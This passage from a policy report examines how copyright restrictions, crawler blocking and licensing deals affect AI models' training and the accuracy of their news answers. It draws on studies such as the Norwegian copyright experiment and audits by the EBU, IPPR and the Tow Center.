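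Newer open collections add synthetic text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines openly licensed and similar sources with synthetic reasoning exercises. In maths and code, a model trained on it matched or beat some models trained on restricted text. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found that this collection came close to FineWeb-Edu's average over 11 tests. But nearly all of its catching up came from two tests that reward practice with instructions, and FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59 on the other nine.

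Missing human writing can also reduce accuracy on specialist tasks. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on only the 1,431 openly licensed research articles in its dataset, rather than all 2,657, lowered its accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Having 46% fewer articles could itself have lowered accuracy, so the loss isn't necessarily due to what the restricted ones contain.

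### Norway's test of newspapers and books

A Norwegian experiment bears most directly on what a government should make developers pay for. After rights holders demanded compensation, the culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what their work adds to Norwegian models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, then added up the models' scores for nine skills, such as summarising, translating and answering questions about the world.

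The model trained with the protected works scored 441.8, about 7% higher than the model trained without them, which scored 414.0. Both processed the same number of tokens, but the larger collection also contained roughly 15 billion extra words of other material, mostly foreign-language text and code, which may account for some of the gain.

The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers started from an existing model by the French company Mistral instead of training one from scratch. The scores were 480.3 without the protected works and 483.0 with them. Mistral's model had already learned a great deal, mainly from English, and much of that apparently carried over. Mistral doesn't publish its training data, so the model may also have been trained on some of the protected Norwegian works.

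Newspapers seemed more useful than books. When the researchers gave the model trained without protected works extra training on newspapers, its score rose from 414.0 to 440.4. Extra training on books raised the score to 427.3, while fiction alone lowered it to 408.2. They didn't give any model the same extra training on ordinary text, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the newspapers themselves. The scoring may also undervalue fiction, which made the model's own writing more varied, because none of the tests measured whether the model could tell a good story.

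After hearing the results, some rights holders wanted to reinterpret agreements that had allowed language research on their newspapers. The project kept its original models private, removed about a billion words of newspaper text from its training data, and trained replacements that performed about as well.

| Text left out | Parameters | Score with it | Score without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
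| Sites that block AI crawlers (Fan and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 42.5 | 42.8 | +0.7% |
| Those sites and 1,158 news publishers (Fan and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 42.5 | 42.6 | +0.2% |
| Text without an open licence (Kandpal and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | 43.7 | 40.8 | −6.6% |
| Protected Norwegian works, starting from scratch (de la Rosa and colleagues) | 7 billion | 441.8 | 414.0 | −6.3% |
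| Protected Norwegian works, starting from Mistral (de la Rosa and colleagues) | 7 billion | 483.0 | 480.3 | −0.6% |

The scores come from different tests, so only the percentages are roughly comparable. Models lose little when plenty of similar text remains and more when it doesn't. This might let publishers in small languages charge more, although the Mistral result suggests that text in a large language can partly replace theirs.

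Standard tests may also miss some of what books contribute, because short multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model predicts long documents. *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models did this less well when trained without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that its hosts withdrew after infringement complaints.

### How much human text is left

Developers could also run short of human text even if no one withheld it. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human writing at around 300 trillion tokens, and expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032 if growth continued. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would be about an eighth of the stock, though not all of the rest is easy to collect. According to Niklaus and colleagues, open collections already cover most of the web that crawlers can reach, and the amount of text available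 there is levelling off.

More human language exists outside the web. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released 242 billion tokens of out-of-copyright books from Harvard Library, and the Common Pile includes transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of YouTube video. But the Harvard books amount to less than 1% of Qwen3's training data. Developers will add more text by rewriting and repeating what they already have than by using libraries.

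### Models kept improving anyway

AI models continued to improve quickly through 2026, while websites blocked crawlers and AI text spread across the web. If a shortage of new human prose were about to severely weaken the models, the damage should have begun to show.

One reason it hasn't is that developers now train models on tasks that a computer can check. A model tries a maths or programming problem many times, and a program checks the answer or runs the code. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to imitate, so the model can learn methods that no person has written down.

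This is consistent with the research on model collapse. Le points out that every successful remedy brings in information from outside the chain of models. Fresh human text does this, and so does a program that reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. Copying output without any check causes the collapse.

The improvement shows that AI can get better without an ever-growing supply of human prose. It probably needs little of it for reasoning. In *MixtureVitae*, synthetic exercises helped most with maths and code, and Microsoft's Phi-4 developers argued that synthetic textbooks are especially good for reasoning. Kang and colleagues note that the developers also acknowledged that such text can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge and make it more likely to make things up.

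Someone has to observe and record new facts about the world before a model can learn them. No program can work out from old text that a council voted last night to close a swimming pool, that a restaurant has opened, that nurses have changed how they use a drug, or that plumbers have found a trick for a badly designed boiler. Proofs are different, because checking one requires only the proof and the rules of logic. The record doesn't have to be an article, and an AI system could transcribe a video of the council meeting. But it can't transcribe a meeting that nobody filmed, or a conversation with an engineer that no reporter had.

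### When the facts change

Even a model that copies its predecessor perfectly will give wrong answers once the facts change. Le tested this with 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between one model and the next. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models became and the more often they gave answers that used to be true. Building each new model on top of the previous one helped when the facts stayed the same, but it preserved more outdated answers when the facts changed.

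Le's formula gives a sense of the size of the problem. Let φ be the share of facts that fresh text supplies in each round, and u the share that change. If models copy everything else perfectly, the share of facts they get right settles at:

φ / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − u))

If no facts change between rounds, u is 0 and the models eventually get every fact right. If 10% of facts change in each round and fresh text covers 15%, they get only 64% right. Raising the coverage to 40% raises accuracy to 87%. Because u is almost zero in maths and very high in local news, a fall in reporting could leave a model badly out of date about a town even if it is still very good at proofs.

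Le also asks who will supply new facts if people can ask a model instead of finding out for themselves. To answer this, Le adapts Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about animals and people who copy each other. Copying spreads because it takes little effort, until so few people are checking the facts that copying is no better than finding out for oneself.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $10 to someone and a wrong answer is worth nothing. Researching the answer costs $3, leaving a gain of $7, while asking a model is free. People will keep switching to the model as long as it is right more than 70% of the time, but as they switch, fewer of them supply it with new facts, so its accuracy settles at 70%. If somebody pays people $2 for each fact they research and record, their cost falls to $1 and accuracy settles at 90%.

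In this model, payment improves AI answers because people are paid for finding out something new. Paying for an archive wouldn't improve them. Reporters differ from the people in the model because they mostly find things out for others and earn a wage for it. But their employers face a similar choice if readers get the facts from a chatbot and the newspaper still has to pay for the reporting.

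## Audits of AI answers: how access to paid and unpaid sources affects accuracy

Retrieval lets an AI system use facts it never learned in training. Researchers audit retrieval by asking a system questions and checking its answers and the sources it cites. These audits provide good evidence that blocking crawlers changes which sources a system cites, but little evidence about whether blocking makes its answers less accurate, and no good evidence that paying publishers makes them more accurate.

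### How well Google's summaries match their sources

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed a summary for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Agarwal and Sen's participants had a summary available for 42% of their searches, but those were everyday searches, whereas half of the trending searches were about sport and only 8% were questions.

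The researchers rated the cited sites with an existing credibility score that runs from 0 to 1 and combines several sets of ratings. Reuters scores 1.0, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The summaries' sources averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results, partly because social media and video sites supplied half of those links but only 14% of the citations. But people pay most attention to the top of the page, and the first result was slightly more credible than the summary's sources on the same searches (0.78 against 0.74).

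An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite less credible sites than ordinary search results do. That study used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news sites. The newer result held for the full first page of results when the researchers switched to those ratings, so the studies probably disagree because they used different searches or dates. Neither study suggests that Google's summaries rely mainly on unreliable sites.

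The researchers then split the summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on another 1.4%. One summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. A typical summary made about 13 claims. Summaries averaged 1.4 unsupported claims each, but 42% had none.

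The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather summaries also did badly because the forecasts had changed by the time the researchers fetched the pages. The language model seems to have been a reliable checker, since people who reviewed 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98.

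These figures measure whether a summary's sources support its claims, not whether the claims are true. A summary can repeat a newspaper's mistake, or state a correct fact that none of its sources mention. The researchers also found that claims from credible sources were not much better supported than claims from poor ones. Licensing a good newspaper might therefore give Google better facts, but it wouldn't stop the model from adding things the newspaper never reported.

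### The broadcasters' test of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, ran a test with the BBC in which journalists, rather than a language model, rated AI assistants' answers. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term, and collected about 3,000 answers. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer (DW, 2025).

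Auditors found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI answers they checked. The most common problem was sourcing, such as missing or misleading credits, which affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*.

Gemini raised the average because 76% of its answers had significant problems, mostly with sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Blind rating should have kept the journalists from favouring one assistant over another. They may still have judged all four too harshly, because public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act against them.

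The EBU found that the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in the part of its own study that repeated that test. The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the October 2025 figures in its campaign for AI rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

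### Most wrong answers start with the wrong page

Newer chatbots do much better on a narrower task. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages and let the chatbots search the web for answers. Over all 2,100 questions, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and GPT-5 got 85.0%. When the researchers removed the answer choices from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The lower figure is probably closer to what users get.

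Chatbots also did badly when a question contained a small mistake. When the researchers altered a fact in some questions, as a user who misremembered a story might, accuracy dropped to between 19% and 70%.

With web search switched off, the chatbots' accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so they could work out some answers from older knowledge, but they depended on newly published pages for much of the rest.

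The chatbots made 39% of their errors because they failed to find a relevant page, and another 33% because they found a page on the same subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English pages that gave figures of 10% to 12%. Only 3% of errors came from misreading the right page.

Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. Many of the Hindi failures involved village-level incidents and local administration, which few English-language outlets cover. A chatbot's access to a particular source therefore probably matters most for the kind of story small local papers write.

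### Reliable sites are more likely to refuse

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

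Many of these rules target training crawlers. In May 2025, about 45% of reputable sites also refused ChatGPT-User, the crawler OpenAI uses to answer users' questions, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites.

Suppose 90 reliable sites and 10 unreliable ones cover a subject. If 45% of the reliable sites and 5% of the unreliable ones block the crawler, about 50 reliable sites and 9 or 10 unreliable ones remain open to it. Unreliable sites then make up 16% of the open sites, up from 10%. The effect on answers could be much smaller, because a search engine doesn't choose pages at random and may still rank the remaining reliable sites first.

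The gap also depends on how sites block crawlers. Some block them at the server, whatever their robots.txt file says. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages using the label of ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked the request. The researchers didn't test whether either kind of blocking affects AI answers.

A small test in August 2026 found little sign that chatbots were repeating a lot of false claims, as would be expected if unreliable sites were filling the gap. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better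 than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did less well. Every chatbot caught the false premise in a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

A chatbot can easily find corrections to propaganda about a war, because reporters and fact-checkers in many countries write about it and some of their pages will be open. But if a false rumour spreads about why a town closed its swimming pool, and the only paper that checked the story blocks crawlers, a chatbot may find nothing to correct the rumour.

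### What happens when the BBC says no

The clearest evidence that blocking changes citations involves the BBC, which blocks AI crawlers. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, reports on a test of four AI tools with 100 news questions. The BBC appeared in none of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5% of their answers, and Perplexity used it in 36% despite the block.

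Tobitt (2026) explains in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC* that when IPPR ran its test in October and November 2025, a publisher could keep its articles out of Google's Gemini, but could not keep them out of Google's AI Overviews without affecting its place in search. Gemini, which the BBC had blocked, used the BBC in none of its answers, while AI Overviews used it in half. The two products differ in other ways, and Google produced a summary for only 61 of the questions, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the block.

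IPPR didn't check whether the answers were right. The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who based all their questions on BBC stories and recorded how often each chatbot cited the BBC.

| Chatbot | Answers citing the BBC | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 69.0% |

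Grok did best of these four, and access to the BBC may have helped it. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini scored 16 points apart although neither used the BBC, so differences between the models clearly matter a lot. Claude's score of 90.4% also shows that a good chatbot can usually find the facts in a BBC story elsewhere. To measure the effect of the block, the researchers would have had to run the same chatbot with and without the BBC's pages.

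### Getting around a paywall

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) found something similar in Canada, where no news publisher had a licensing deal with a major AI company. Bridgman and Owen chose 140 articles from seven outlets and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok general questions about the events the articles covered. The answers included at least some of an article's distinctive reporting 70% of the time for free outlets and 64% for outlets with a paywall. With only 140 articles, a gap that small could be due to chance.

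In most cases the chatbots had found the paywalled story free on another site. In some, the logs showed that they cited the paywalled page itself and reproduced long passages from it. About half of the answers linked to a Canadian news site.

Of the answers that covered an article's distinctive reporting, 51% diverged from the article in some way. Some of these differences were probably errors, while others may have come from another outlet's account. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did most of the judging and the researchers used the companies' cheaper chatbots.

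Both studies used stories from large outlets, whose news other newsrooms often cover too. Neither tested a set of stories that only one newsroom had reported.

### Whether a licence improves the answers

The best-known test that includes licensed publishers is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in CJR by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In February 2025, the center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search could find every article from its excerpt. The AI tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

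Licensing deals made no consistent difference to how accurately the tools identified publishers' articles. Time magazine, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers identified most accurately. But ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner also had a deal with OpenAI. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other websites for three of ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner, so a licensed publisher can still lose both credit and visitors.

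Permission to crawl publishers' sites didn't guarantee good answers either. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, but it declined more questions than it answered. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, even though the publisher had blocked Perplexity's crawler and had no deal with the company.

This is weak evidence about licences today. AI search has improved much since early 2025, and the researchers tried each excerpt only once per tool. Ten excerpts are too few to judge one publisher. The tools had to identify where a quotation came from, which few people ask a chatbot to do. A tool that fails at this might still get the facts in the article right. Time's good result could simply reflect how often other websites quote a famous magazine.

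Newer comparisons measure how often AI tools cite licensed publishers, not how accurate the answers are. ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers to IPPR's questions. Gemini, which the deal doesn't cover, used the Guardian in 53%. The newspaper is free to read and covers most of the subjects people ask about, which could explain why both chatbots used it so often. The higher ChatGPT citation counts for OpenAI's partners in June 2026 may also have causes other than the licences. No published audit seems to have compared the accuracy of recent answers about licensed and unlicensed publishers.

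### Why a before-and-after comparison can mislead

An audit measures errors on chosen questions at a particular date. If a publisher signs a licence in March and chatbots make fewer mistakes about its stories in October, the licence may not be the cause. In the BBC's repeated test, the share of answers with significant problems fell by 14 percentage points within months. A publisher that signed a deal during that time could easily have credited it with an improvement that every publisher was seeing. Comparing the publisher with similar unlicensed ones over the same months would help, but these are hard to find because AI companies mostly sign with large publishers whose stories are already easy to find.

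The choice of questions creates a bigger gap in the evidence. Suzgun and colleagues, Bridgman and Owen, and the Tow Center all based their questions on published articles. If a town's only newspaper closes, the stories it would have published can't be used to write questions. A chatbot could keep scoring 90% on such a test while becoming less and less able to answer questions about the town. These audits therefore can't detect lost reporting, the main harm that payment is supposed to prevent.

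### Two experiments that would settle it

The first experiment would measure how access to a publisher's pages affects the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Researchers would ask one chatbot the same questions on the same day, randomly allowing or blocking access to those pages each time. Journalists would grade the answers without knowing which ones were produced with access. An AI company could do this easily, and outsiders could do it with a search tool that lets them exclude websites.

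The questions should cover both stories that only the publisher had and stories that everyone covered. In some runs, the researchers should hide other sites' copies and rewrites of the publisher's stories, to separate the value of the reporting from the value of one publisher's website. If access raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, they would need about 700 questions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

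The second experiment would measure how newsroom grants affect the accuracy of chatbots' answers. If California awarded some of its grants by lottery, researchers could wait a year and then ask chatbots about the towns whose papers had won and lost. They would draw the questions from public records, such as council minutes and court files, so that they could ask as many questions about towns without a reporter as about towns with one. If chatbots answered 70% of questions correctly for the winning towns and 60% for the losing ones, the grants would have raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.

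If the grants didn't improve chatbots' answers, the result would be harder to interpret. The grants might have paid for no new reporting, or the newspapers might have published good stories that chatbots couldn't fetch. To find out, the researchers would need to count the new stories and record which papers blocked crawlers. Better still, they could draw lots a second time, offering half the papers in each group a licence that gives AI companies access. If answers improved only in towns whose papers had both the grant and the licence, a government would know it had to both pay for the reporting and make sure AI systems could read it.
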